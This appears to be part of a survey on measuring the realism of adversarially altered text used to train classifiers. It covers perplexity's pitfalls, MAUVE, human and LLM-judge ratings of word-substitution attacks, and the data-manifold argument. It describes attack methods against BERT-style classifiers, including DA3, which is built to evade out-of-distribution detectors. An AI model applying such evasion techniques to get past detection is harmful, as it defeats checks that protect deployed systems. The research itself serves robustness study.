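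Repeating part of a text makes it worse but can lower its perplexity, which counts as a better score. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each passage once, mean perplexity fell from 412 to 36, and only 2.4% of the passages scored worse. With twelve repeats, the mean was 4.84. Repeating only the final token lowered the mean to 235 even though 70% of the passages scored worse, because a few very short passages with enormous perplexities dominate the mean. This is a reason to average the logarithms or report medians.

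Punctuation affects the model's perplexity more than it affects a reader. Deleting the last punctuation mark raised mean perplexity from 169 to 280, and deleting all punctuation raised it to 690.

These faults have little effect on the 2019 comparison because all three methods keep the number and order of the words, the reviews are long, and Barham and Feizi had removed the punctuation beforehand. They matter more for attacks that insert phrases or rewrite sentences, and for any comparison between datasets.

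### Typing errors and reversed meanings

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* that perplexity is a poor guide to whether a reader would notice an attack. In their example, "This film is good" has a perplexity of 136.60 under GPT-2. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises perplexity only to 237.38, while misspelling it as "goodd" raises perplexity to 1,044.97.

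"This film is bad" is a natural sentence, so a measure of realism should score it well. The example's failure is in label preservation, a separate property that perplexity was not designed to measure.

Perplexity fails as a measure of realism for "goodd". People do type "goodd", and a film review with one such typo is believable. But the model assigns higher probability to edited spelling, so this common error gets a very low probability. Misspelt training text will therefore tend to look unrealistic when judged by perplexity, even where a deployed classifier will receive the same misspellings.

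How much such errors raise perplexity also depends on the dataset. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared their character-level attack, Charmer, with TextFooler, which swaps words for synonyms. On news articles, Charmer changed 3.7 characters on average and TextFooler 53, and the altered texts had perplexities of 161 and 334. On short film-review snippets, the perplexities were 569 for Charmer and 539 for TextFooler, and on a natural language inference dataset they were 999 and 577. By this measure, the typing errors look more realistic than the synonyms on news articles but less realistic on the other two datasets. Length is probably the main reason, since a single odd word raises perplexity more in a short sentence.

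### Which model does the scoring

Perplexity depends on both the text and the scoring model, and the choice of units alone can change it a great deal. At a perplexity of 117.93 per word, a 240-word review has a log-probability of about −1,145. If another model gave the review the same probability but split it into 300 tokens, the perplexity per token would be 45. *Ask a Local* (2025) explains that once a model has seen the first part of a word, the rest is easy to predict, so splitting words into more pieces lowers the perplexity per token.

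One remedy is to divide by something that does not depend on the model. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) uses bits per byte, the negative base-2 logarithm of the text's probability, divided by the number of bytes in the raw text. *zip2zip* (2025) uses the equivalent conversion for perplexity, $\text{PPL}^{1/\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the average number of bytes per token. Whether this makes scores from different models fully comparable is disputed. The first myth listed in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) is that bits per byte does not depend on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. In altered text, a misspelling can also split one familiar token into several. The original and altered versions then have different token counts $N$, so the change in total log-probability is the safer figure to report.

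Perplexity also depends on the scoring model's training text. Large models learn from a mixture of languages, slang and computer code, which *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) says distorts the results when the aim is to judge English. It instead used a much simpler model, trained only on English novels, that predicts each word from the few before it. Barham and Feizi similarly trained their language model on film reviews. This was a good choice because the claim is about closeness to the text the classifier learns from, which a model of film reviews measures more directly than a model of the whole web.

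Choosing the scoring model with the lowest perplexity on ordinary text is not a safe rule either. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied compact transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2. They proved that if such a model predicts any one sequence accurately and confidently, it also predicts some other sequence wrongly, even though that sequence has very low perplexity under the model.

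### The most probable text is not typical

Lower perplexity is not always better, because the most probable text is not necessarily the most realistic. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a perplexity of 1.67. A typical sequence has about 60 heads and a higher perplexity of 1.96, but it looks more like the output of that coin than 100 heads in a row does.

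Language behaves in the same way. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had GPT-2 Large continue web pages by several methods and compared the results with what people had written:

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Share stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable next token every time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (keeps the 16 most probable continuations) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
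| Random sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Random sampling from the likeliest tokens (95% of the probability) | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The text with the lowest perplexity was the least human-like. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so they keep returning to less predictable, more informative words. They recommend aiming for a perplexity close to that of human text, so a score below the human level also indicates less realistic text.

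Newer models show the same effect less strongly. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), people's personal narratives had a mean perplexity of 22.8 under GPT-2, compared with 17.7 for rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), a version of Mistral-7B that rewrites AI text in a human style scored 9.03, while the human reference text scored 23.69. Two smaller models scored 26.69 and 27.15, much closer to the human figure. Ranking these texts by low perplexity would put the human text last in the first study and well behind Mistral-7B's in the second.

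Within the ordinary range, more probable text tends to be better. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowdworkers rated responses across a wide range of model likelihoods. Likelihood was a good proxy for their ratings, except that the most likely responses tended to be repetitive or nonsensical. The three 2019 methods avoided this problem because they all raised perplexity slightly above that of the original reviews, but an attack that minimises perplexity could produce such text.

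### Comparing whole sets of text

An average can also match while the texts behind it do not. Two reviews with perplexities of 50 and 200 have the same geometric mean as two reviews that both score 100. More generally, let $G$ be the distribution of the altered texts and $R$ the scoring model, and suppose that every text has $L$ tokens. Then

$$L\,\ln \text{PPL} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[-\ln R(x)] = H(G) + \mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,R)$$

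The entropy $H(G)$ measures how varied the texts are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(G\|R)$ measures how far their distribution is from the scoring model's, and is zero when the two are identical. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) points out that a lower score may therefore mean a closer match or merely less variety. An attack that inserted the same fluent phrase into every review could score well on each one, even though the reviews in a real collection don't all share a phrase.

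Researchers who build text generators now often report the variety of words within each text alongside perplexity, a practice that *Generative Frontiers* (2026) traces to the problem of repetitive output. This measure detects repetition within a text, but not whether a generator keeps producing the same text. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that a generator can achieve the best trade-off between perplexity and word variety by alternating between two fluent, varied documents. *Open CDLM* (2026) proves a related result: for any collection of texts of equal length, some mixture of at most three of them has exactly the same perplexity and average word variety as the whole collection. If each text is plotted as a point with its two scores as coordinates, the collection's average lies among the points, and three points are always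 enough to form a triangle around it. Scoring more texts does not help, because the averages do not show whether the texts differ from one another.

MAUVE, a measure from Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, compares the two distributions directly. It looks for two kinds of error: producing text that people would not write, and failing to produce text that they would. Let $P$ be the distribution of human text and $Q$ that of the other text. MAUVE mixes them in every proportion, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and plots the points

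$$\big(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\big)$$

where $c$ is a scaling constant, usually 5. The score is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and falls towards 0 as they separate. Mixing is necessary because the divergence between $P$ and $Q$ themselves is infinite whenever one of them contains a text that the other never produces.

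Nobody knows the probability of every possible text, so the calculation works on groups of similar texts. A language model turns each text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors from both sources into 500 groups. The proportion of each source's texts in each group approximates $P$ and $Q$. For example, if there were only two groups, with human texts split 50–50 between them and altered texts split 90–10, the mixture at $\lambda = 0.5$ would be 70–30. The two divergences would be 0.116 and 0.087, giving the point (0.56, 0.65) on the curve, compared with (1, 1) for identical distributions.

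To compare perplexity with MAUVE, Pillutla and colleagues built deliberately bad text. They drew the first 15% of each passage at random from the vocabulary, then chose each later token to bring the running perplexity as close as possible to the human level. The resulting gibberish differed from human text in perplexity by only 0.05, while good text generated by the same model differed by 1.54, so the gibberish was closer to human text by this measure. On MAUVE, where higher scores mean closer to human text, the gibberish scored 0.06 and the good text 0.94.

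MAUVE also agreed better with human judgements than the perplexity gap did. Pillutla and colleagues ranked eight combinations of model and sampling method by how human-like crowdworkers found the output. The rank correlation with their ranking was 0.952 for MAUVE and 0.810 for the perplexity gap. With only eight items, a few swapped places account for the difference, and 0.810 is still a fairly strong correlation.

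MAUVE would be awkward to use for adversarial training. It needs large samples (Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 texts per setting) and cannot score an individual review. A review altered by a few words would also tend to fall in the same group as the original, so MAUVE might miss the change. It does not use labels, and a vector that matches no word is as much of a problem for it as for perplexity.

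### Comparing a text with its own original

The best defence of perplexity is that Barham and Feizi (2019) used it to compare reviews with altered versions of the same reviews, under one scoring model. Topic, length, style and tokens are nearly the same on both sides, so their effects largely cancel out. Barham and Feizi report a test perplexity of 114.77 for the language model and 117.93 for the sample of unaltered test reviews. That difference of 3.16, between two figures for ordinary reviews, is almost three times SPGD's gap, so SPGD's gap would be meaningless without the pairing.

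There is also a theoretical argument for pairing. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats a sentence's probability as depending on how likely anyone is to express its message and how well formed it is. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" because few people are called Cordelia, though both are grammatical. If two sentences carry the same message, the difference in their probabilities reflects form. The paper therefore predicts that probability will track people's judgements within matched pairs but will not separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in general. It tests this on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese.

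Ge and colleagues collected 20,981 pairs of original and adversarial texts from five attacks, three classifiers and two film-review datasets, and scored them with GPT-2. The adversarial texts had higher mean perplexity in all 30 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset. For BERT on short snippets, a synonym-swapping attack raised it from 317 to 793. The average rise in log perplexity was at least 1.1 standard deviations in every experiment. If the differences between pairs are roughly normal, at least about 86% of the adversarial texts had higher perplexity than their originals.

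The same data show why the pairing is essential. The unaltered snippets had a mean perplexity of a little over 300 and a standard deviation of around 600. Many ordinary sentences therefore have higher perplexity than the average adversarial one, so the perplexity of a single text is weak evidence of whether anyone has tampered with it.

Ge and colleagues also used perplexity to repair attacked text. Their program predicts replacements for unknown words, then tries synonyms for the words that most influence the classifier and keeps whichever give the lowest perplexity. Under one attack on snippets, this raised BERT's accuracy from 25.0% to 80.3%, while accuracy on clean text fell from 90.1% to 89.6%. Perplexity evidently helps to find wording that the classifier handles correctly, but it is unclear how much, because they did not report results for randomly chosen synonyms, which might also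 have disrupted a carefully tuned attack.

Comparing a sentence's perplexity before and after an alteration works only if the alteration preserves the meaning. When "good" becomes "bad", the meaning changes, and part of the rise from 136.60 to 237.38 may arise because GPT-2's training data contains more praise of films than criticism. A perplexity gap is therefore easiest to interpret once the meaning has been checked by a reader or with a different kind of measure.

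## Human judgement and other measures of realism

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which is only part of what people mean by "realistic". They may mean that a text is fluent, so that it reads smoothly and follows the rules of grammar. They may mean that it is natural, so that readers would take it for a person's writing. In adversarial training, they may also mean that the text still deserves its label, or that it resembles the text the classifier learned from. An altered text can have one of these properties and lack another:

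| Original | Altered version | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great character interaction." | "Gargantuan character interaction." | Correct grammar | Naturalness |
| "This film is good" | "This film is bad" | Fluency and naturalness | The correct label |
| "This film is good" | "This film is goodd" | The correct label and a believable slip | Fluency |
| "A moving, beautifully acted drama." | "omg cried twice, go see it" | Naturalness and the correct label | Closeness to a training set of newspaper reviews |

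The claim that realistic text improves generalisation is therefore four claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

### Four constraints on altered text

The "gargantuan" example is real output from TextFooler. It comes from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, in which Morris, Lifland and colleagues set out what an adversarial text must satisfy besides fooling the model. For a classifier $F$, an original $x$ and an altered version $x'$, they require

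$$G(F,x')=1 \quad\text{and}\quad C_i(x,x')=1 \;\text{ for every constraint } i$$

where $G$ is 1 if the attack reaches its goal and $C_i$ is 1 if the pair of texts meets constraint $i$. They proposed four kinds of constraint and illustrated each with a version of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it:

| Constraint | What it requires | A version that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
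| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" |
| Overlap | Most characters stay the same | "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" |
| Non-suspicion | Readers do not suspect a change | "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" |

Changes that preserve a text's meaning usually preserve its label, but not always. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer for a classifier that distinguishes modern from early modern English. A change in meaning can also leave the label intact, as when "the acting is superb" becomes "the music is superb" in a positive review. Overlap measures the size of the change, so it is a poor measure of how realistic the result is. Whether a text looks suspicious depends on context,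 since a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework might look odd in an academic paper.

Morris and colleagues then checked how well TextFooler and the older genetic attack met these constraints. They showed crowdworkers each original beside its altered version and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). An automatic grammar checker found more errors in the altered version than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Some were errors people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". When crowdworkers saw a mixture of real and altered film-review snippets, they identified 69.2% correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

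Attacks of this kind already include automatic limits on meaning. TextFooler accepts a replacement only if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word's (vectors pointing the same way score 1, vectors at right angles 0). Morris and colleagues asked people which swaps preserved meaning and raised the minimum to 0.9. In the same way they set a minimum of 0.98 for the similarity between vectors representing the whole passages, and they added the grammar checker. The search procedure stayed the same, but the attack on BERT now mostly failed:

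| Dataset | Success with TextFooler's own limits | Success with limits matched to human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review snippets | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (inference) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (inference) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Ratings for preserved meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, and crowdworkers' accuracy at spotting altered snippets fell to 58.8%. When only one constraint was dropped, the success rate on IMDB rose to 87.1% without the stricter word-similarity limit, 45.0% without the sentence-similarity limit, and 15.0% without the grammar checker. Most of TextFooler's successes therefore depended on replacement words that people do not accept as synonyms, and the grammar checker made little difference.

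*Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports a similar conflict in its human ratings. Every attack preserved sentiment less well as it fooled the classifier more often.

### What 378 readers made of altered reviews

Most attack papers used only a handful of raters to check their output, and usually tested only their own attack. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) made the largest comparison in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. They recruited 378 adults, 200 of them through a crowdsourcing site. They ran nine word-level attacks against classifiers for IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp reviews, and chose just over 3,000 altered texts of at most 50 words.

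Each reader saw five altered and five original texts in random order. For each one, the reader chose a positive or negative label, rated how clear the meaning was, and said whether a person had written the text or a computer had altered it. Readers then saw four more altered texts, first alone and then beside the originals, and rated how well the meaning had survived. The two ratings of meaning run from 1 to 4:

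| Attack | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Clarity | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
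| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | 3.44 | – |

The share of correct labels was significantly lower than for the originals in five of the nine attacks, but not in the top four. For BAE and CLARE, it was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Dyrmishi and colleagues say that readers would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class. That overstates the attacks' effect on the label, because readers also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals. Suppose they made mistakes at that rate on altered texts too, and let $p$ be the share whose correct label really changed. Then

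$$0.8878\,(1-p) + 0.1122\,p = 0.7186$$

which gives $p \approx 0.22$. The same calculation gives about 43% for BAE and CLARE and 4% for TextFooler. Some of these texts may have become ambiguous instead of switching sides, but that is a less likely explanation for CLARE, whose texts were the second clearest of the nine.

Readers were about three times as likely to suspect an altered text as an original. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right 69.5% of the time, almost exactly the figure that Morris and colleagues found with different readers. Readers suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they found "not clear" but only 25.5% of those they found "very clear", which is not much higher than the rate for originals. In the texts they suspected, they picked out 45% of the altered words, or 52% when told how many words had changed.

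Dyrmishi and colleagues varied the share of changed words in steps of 5%, up to 40%. When an attack changed more words, readers suspected the text more often and found it less clear and less faithful to the original. But the share of changed words had no detectable effect on whether they chose the correct label. Which words change apparently matters much more to the label than how many. This is a problem for SPGD, because its only protection for the label was a limit on how many words it perturbs.

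FGA and IGA change at most 20% of the words. This limit gave their texts an advantage in looking natural and may partly explain FGA's low suspicion score.

One result in the study is probably due to a coding error. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers found grammatical errors more often in texts they took to be human, and conclude that grammar has no positive link with naturalness. But the question was whether the text *respects* the rules of grammar, so "yes" should mean that it has no errors. If the answers are read that way, readers suspected 44.6% of the grammatical texts and 73.0% of the ungrammatical ones, as one would expect.

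Two other odd results make sense if the scores for texts seen alone count grammatical texts rather than errors. The first is that CLARE has the highest score for errors in texts seen alone and the lowest for errors added to the original, while BERT-Attack has the reverse. The second is that readers seemed to report fewer errors as more words changed, although an automatic checker found more.

### Fluent replacements and wrong labels

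BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack get their replacement words from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words around it. Given "the acting was ___ throughout", the model might predict "superb", "fine" or "dreadful", since all three fit the gap. The prediction task doesn't favour words that mean the same as the original. TextFooler instead takes replacements from a set of embeddings designed to place synonyms close together and opposites far apart. Its sentences are clumsier, but they usually keep the reviewer's opinion.

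Across the nine attacks, the share of texts with the correct label has a correlation of only 0.09 with the share that readers suspected, but 0.87 with preserved meaning. The contrast is large, although nine attacks are few and readers rated preserved meaning on different texts from those they labelled. A developer can learn almost nothing about whether the labels are still right from how natural an attack's output looks.

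Searching for the model's mistakes raises the proportion of examples with wrong labels. Suppose that 5% of fluent replacements reverse the correct label, and that the classifier changes its answer on 90% of those reversals and 5% of the harmless replacements. Out of 1,000 replacements, 50 are reversals, and the classifier rightly changes its answer on 45 of them. It wrongly changes its answer on about 48 of the 950 harmless ones. Nearly half of the changes counted as successful attacks are therefore correct answers, and adversarial training would teach the model to get them wrong. The proportion rises as the classifier becomes more robust, reaching 83% if it wrongly changes its answer on only 1% of the harmless replacements.

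Choosing training text by fluency alone is therefore risky, at least for sentiment. A filter that kept the most natural-looking texts would favour BAE over TextFooler, and perhaps two fifths of the BAE texts have wrong labels. If training on them lowered accuracy, the wrong labels could be the cause, so the result would be weak evidence about whether fluency helps. A fair test of the 2019 claim has to check the labels separately from fluency.

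BAE was rated better on news. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had three English teachers rate altered news titles from 1 to 5. BAE scored 3.01 for fluency and 3.02 for preserved meaning, against 2.17 and 1.88 for TextFooler. The task may explain part of BAE's better result, since an attack can push a headline from "sport" to "business" without reversing anyone's opinion. Sampling may explain more of it, because Chiang and Lee drew at random from each attack's output, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included many heavily altered texts from every attack. If BAE usually changes few words, its ordinary output is better than the texts in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey.

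### Distance from the training data

Readers cannot judge how close a text is to a classifier's training data, because they have not seen that data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *DA3*, measured it with two quantities taken from the classifier. One is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its preferred label:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_y\, p(y\mid x;\theta)$$

MSP stands for maximum softmax probability, and a low value suggests that the input is unlike anything in training. The other is the Mahalanobis distance. The classifier represents a text internally as a vector $h$. If the training texts' vectors have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the distance is

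$$\text{MD}(x) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

This is the ordinary distance from the average training text, rescaled by how much the training texts vary in each direction. Suppose $h$ has two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A text 2 units from the mean along the first coordinate is at a distance of 1, which is unremarkable. A text 2 units from the mean along the second is at a distance of 4, because training texts are rarely that far from the mean in that direction.

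Wang and colleagues applied both measures to texts that BERT-Attack had altered to fool BERT. Most original texts had a confidence above 0.9. On a dataset of sentence pairs used to test paraphrase detection, most altered texts had a confidence below 0.6. The altered texts also tended to lie further from the training data, though this was clearer for film-review snippets than for the sentence pairs.

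They then built an attack, also called DA3, whose output should look ordinary by both measures. It fine-tunes a masked language model to propose replacements that minimise

$$\sum_{x'}\left[\frac{e^{p(y\mid x')}}{e^{p(y\mid x')}+e^{p(y'\mid x')}} + \log \text{MD}(x')\right]$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $y'$ the wrong one. The first term falls as the classifier becomes surer of the wrong label, and the second as the text moves closer to the training data. The attack then works through the most influential words, as TextFooler does.

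To score attacks, Wang and colleagues count a success only if a detector based on one of the two measures fails to flag it:

$$\text{NASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{failed attacks} + \text{flagged successes}}{\text{all texts attacked}}$$

If 20 of 100 attacks fail and the detector flags 30 of the 80 successes, the non-detectable attack success rate is 50%. Their figures for film-review snippets imply that the detectors flagged these shares of the successful attacks on BERT and on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT:

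| Attack | BERT, by confidence | BERT, by distance | RoBERTa, by confidence | RoBERTa, by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 43.8% | 3.4% | 22.9% | 2.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 42.5% | 6.0% | 24.3% | 3.1% |
| A2T | 48.6% | 70.8% | 28.7% | 2.4% |
| DeepWordBug (typing errors) | 29.7% | 1.4% | 16.8% | 1.0% |
| DA3 | 29.7% | 2.7% | 19.9% | 0.6% |

DA3 evades both detectors better than the other word-level attacks. But crude typing errors do about as well, although a spell-checker would catch many of them, so closeness as these detectors measure it is a different property from fluency.

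The scores also depend heavily on which model supplies them. Measured by distance, A2T's output looks far from the training data under BERT but entirely normal under RoBERTa. Part of the difference may lie in the texts, since each attack ran separately against each model, but readers would probably not find one set so much stranger than the other. The classifier also changes during adversarial training, so the same altered review can move closer to the training data in the model's representation even though its wording stays the same.

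Measuring realism by confidence also makes it harder to test whether realism helps. The model misclassifies every adversarial example, so high confidence means high confidence in the *wrong* label, and therefore a high loss. The examples that count as closest to the data are then also the hardest, and if they improved accuracy more, one could not tell whether realism or difficulty was responsible. A review whose meaning had truly reversed would also score well, because a good classifier would be confident in its new label.

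Making the adversarial text look more ordinary also weakened the attack. Adding the confidence term reduced the share of snippets on which DA3 fooled BERT from 98.3% to 77.2%, but it also reduced the share of successful attacks flagged by confidence from 51.9% to 29.7%.

Three judges read 50 pairs of original and altered texts from each of two datasets. On snippets, their majority label was correct for 74% of the originals and 68% of DA3's versions, a difference of three texts. The sample is too small to show whether DA3 preserves labels better or worse than other attacks, and the low score on the originals suggests the judgements were noisy.

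### Limits of human ratings

Human ratings are the most direct measure of naturalness and label preservation, but collecting them for a whole training set is slow and expensive. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per judgement of meaning and collected ten judgements per example. At that rate, checking the 7,382 examples that TextFooler produced from one small dataset would cost about $4,400, and a developer would have to pay again for each new batch. People can instead check a sample, or help set a threshold that a program applies.

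The wording of the question affects raters' answers. Morris and colleagues warn that raters asked how "similar" two sentences are tend to give high scores to any pair that shares most of its words, including a sentence and its opposite. Asking whether the change preserves the meaning avoids this problem, though on average only about half the raters chose the same point on the five-point scale.

Results also vary with the readers. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people with professional proficiency in English suspected 64.6% of the altered texts, native speakers 57.0% and people with limited proficiency 54.8%. The comparison does not include how often each group suspected the original texts, so it is unclear whether the professional group was better at spotting alterations or just more suspicious. All three groups labelled a similar share of the altered texts correctly, from 70.7%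 to 72.6%.

All three datasets in the 378-person study consist of English reviews labelled positive or negative, where one adjective can decide the label. Adversarial changes may preserve the label more often in tasks where the evidence is spread over many words, such as sorting articles by topic. The study covered only word replacement and short texts, so it gives little guidance on inserted sentences, full paraphrases or long documents. More recent work has often returned to small panels. *Q-FAKER* (2025) used four people, though they answered separate questions about the label, the meaning and whether the sentence seemed human-written.

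### Language models as judges

Language models can rate far more text than people can. Chiang and Lee paid an English teacher $140 to rate 200 stories, while rating them with an OpenAI model cost under $5. They also asked ChatGPT the same questions about the altered news titles as they had asked the teachers. Like the teachers, ChatGPT rated BAE's output above that of TextFooler and PWWS, and rated all three below the original titles. But its scores were higher overall. It gave BAE 3.71 for both fluency and preserved meaning, where the teachers had given about 3.0.

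A filter for training data needs agreement about individual texts, which does not follow from agreement about which attack is better. On stories written by people, the rank correlation between the teachers' grammar ratings and those of another OpenAI model was only 0.14. Ignoring ties, the two would agree on which of two stories was more grammatical about 57% of the time. The teachers agreed only weakly with one another on grammar, so the low correlation is partly due to the vagueness of the question.

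Those models are long out of date, but a small model in later work also overrated damaged text. *YESciEval* (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to grade summaries of scientific research. Its grades generally matched human judgement on normal summaries, but they stayed too high when the summaries were deliberately corrupted, with changes ranging from subtle to extreme. A judge of adversarial text has to grade this kind of input reliably.

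The instructions given to a model can also make its ratings lenient. *SilentStriker* (2025), which attacks language models by flipping bits in their stored parameters, used a GPT model to rate how natural the damaged models' output was. The prompt included the instruction to be "as generous as possible" and allowed 60 to 80 points out of 100 for a sentence that might be meaningless. These scores are not comparable with judgements of whether a person wrote the text.

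Asking a model separate questions about a text can still reveal differences that a single realism score would hide. *LBA* (2026) had GPT-4o assess whether altered texts were fluent and whether they still supported the original answer (consistency). Of the film-review snippets altered by Texthoaxer, an older attack, 66.1% were consistent and 34.5% were fluent. The altered news articles were less often fluent (13.7%) but more often consistent (82.1%), so their labels were more trustworthy by GPT-4o's assessment.

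Model judges can agree with one another and still differ from human raters. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 model judges with human raters on text in eight Indian languages. On subjective questions, the models agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58–66% as much as people agreed among themselves. Averaging the models' scores brought the result closer to the models' shared opinion but no closer to the human one. The gap mostly closed on the one question with a verifiable answer. If the same holds for adversarial text, model judges should be more dependable for checking labels than for rating naturalness.

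*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) recommends validating a judge against human raters for each model, prompt, setting and quality being rated. It also notes that most studies in its field report correlations, which can hide a constant bias. If a judge rates every text one point higher than people do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs, but a filter that accepts scores above 4 would accept texts that people rate just above 3.

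## Why closeness to the data might improve generalisation

Why should a classifier learn more from altered text that resembles ordinary text? The usual answer comes from research on images and relies on the data manifold, the small region of all possible inputs in which real data lie. Most grids of random pixels look like static and most random strings of words are gibberish, so photographs and film reviews fill only a tiny part of the space open to them. The argument has four premises:

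1. Test inputs lie on the data manifold.
2. If a classifier mislabels an altered input that lies on the manifold and still deserves its original label, it has made an ordinary mistake, of the kind that lowers clean accuracy.
3. Training on such mistakes removes them.
4. A generative model, a program that has learned to produce realistic data, can find them.

If all four conditions hold, training on realistic adversarial examples should raise clean accuracy. The argument doesn't cover accuracy on other domains or robustness to attacks, because restaurant reviews may lie off the manifold of film reviews, and an attacker can use text that lies off it too.

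### The evidence from images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made this argument and tested it on images. For an image with label $y$, they define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered version $\tilde x$ for which

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y \quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x) > p(y'\mid\tilde x)\;\text{ for every other label } y'$$

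Here $f$ is the classifier and $p$ gives the true probability of each label under the data distribution. The second condition excludes a handwritten five altered so much that it is now more likely to be a six.

To find such images, they used a pair of networks. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its latent code $z$, and a decoder turns a code back into an image. Instead of changing pixels, they shifted the code by the most damaging amount $\zeta$ within a limit $\eta$:

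$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f(\text{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)$$

The decoder can only output the kind of image it has learned to produce, so the changes look meaningful, such as an eight losing its tail. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class to keep the label from changing. They then trained classifiers on the decoded images, using between 250 and 40,000 training images and averaging the results over five networks each time.

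One dataset, FONTS, was synthetic. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. Because Stutz and colleagues had written the program that drew the letters, they knew this manifold exactly. For the other datasets they had to learn an approximation:

| Dataset | Source of the manifold | Effect of on-manifold training on test error |
|---|---|---|
| FONTS | Known exactly | Large reduction, especially with few training images |
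| FONTS | Learned | Benefit preserved |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | Learned | Smaller but still significant reduction |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Learned | Benefit faded |
| CelebA (faces) | Learned, with difficulty | Benefit faded |

The gains therefore depended on how well the generator approximated the manifold. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Stutz and colleagues recovered the gains without a generator by applying the most damaging shift, shear, scaling and rotation to each real image. These transformations worked better than random ones, so searching for mistakes helped beyond what realism alone provided.

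For ordinary adversarial examples on FONTS, by contrast, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, which means that the perturbation had led straight off the manifold. Training on these examples took roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the accuracy of ordinary training.

Networks have far more room for mistakes off the manifold than on it. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated that natural images of one class vary along about 20 dimensions. The images that a standard network confidently assigned to a class filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, and almost none of those images will appear in a test set.

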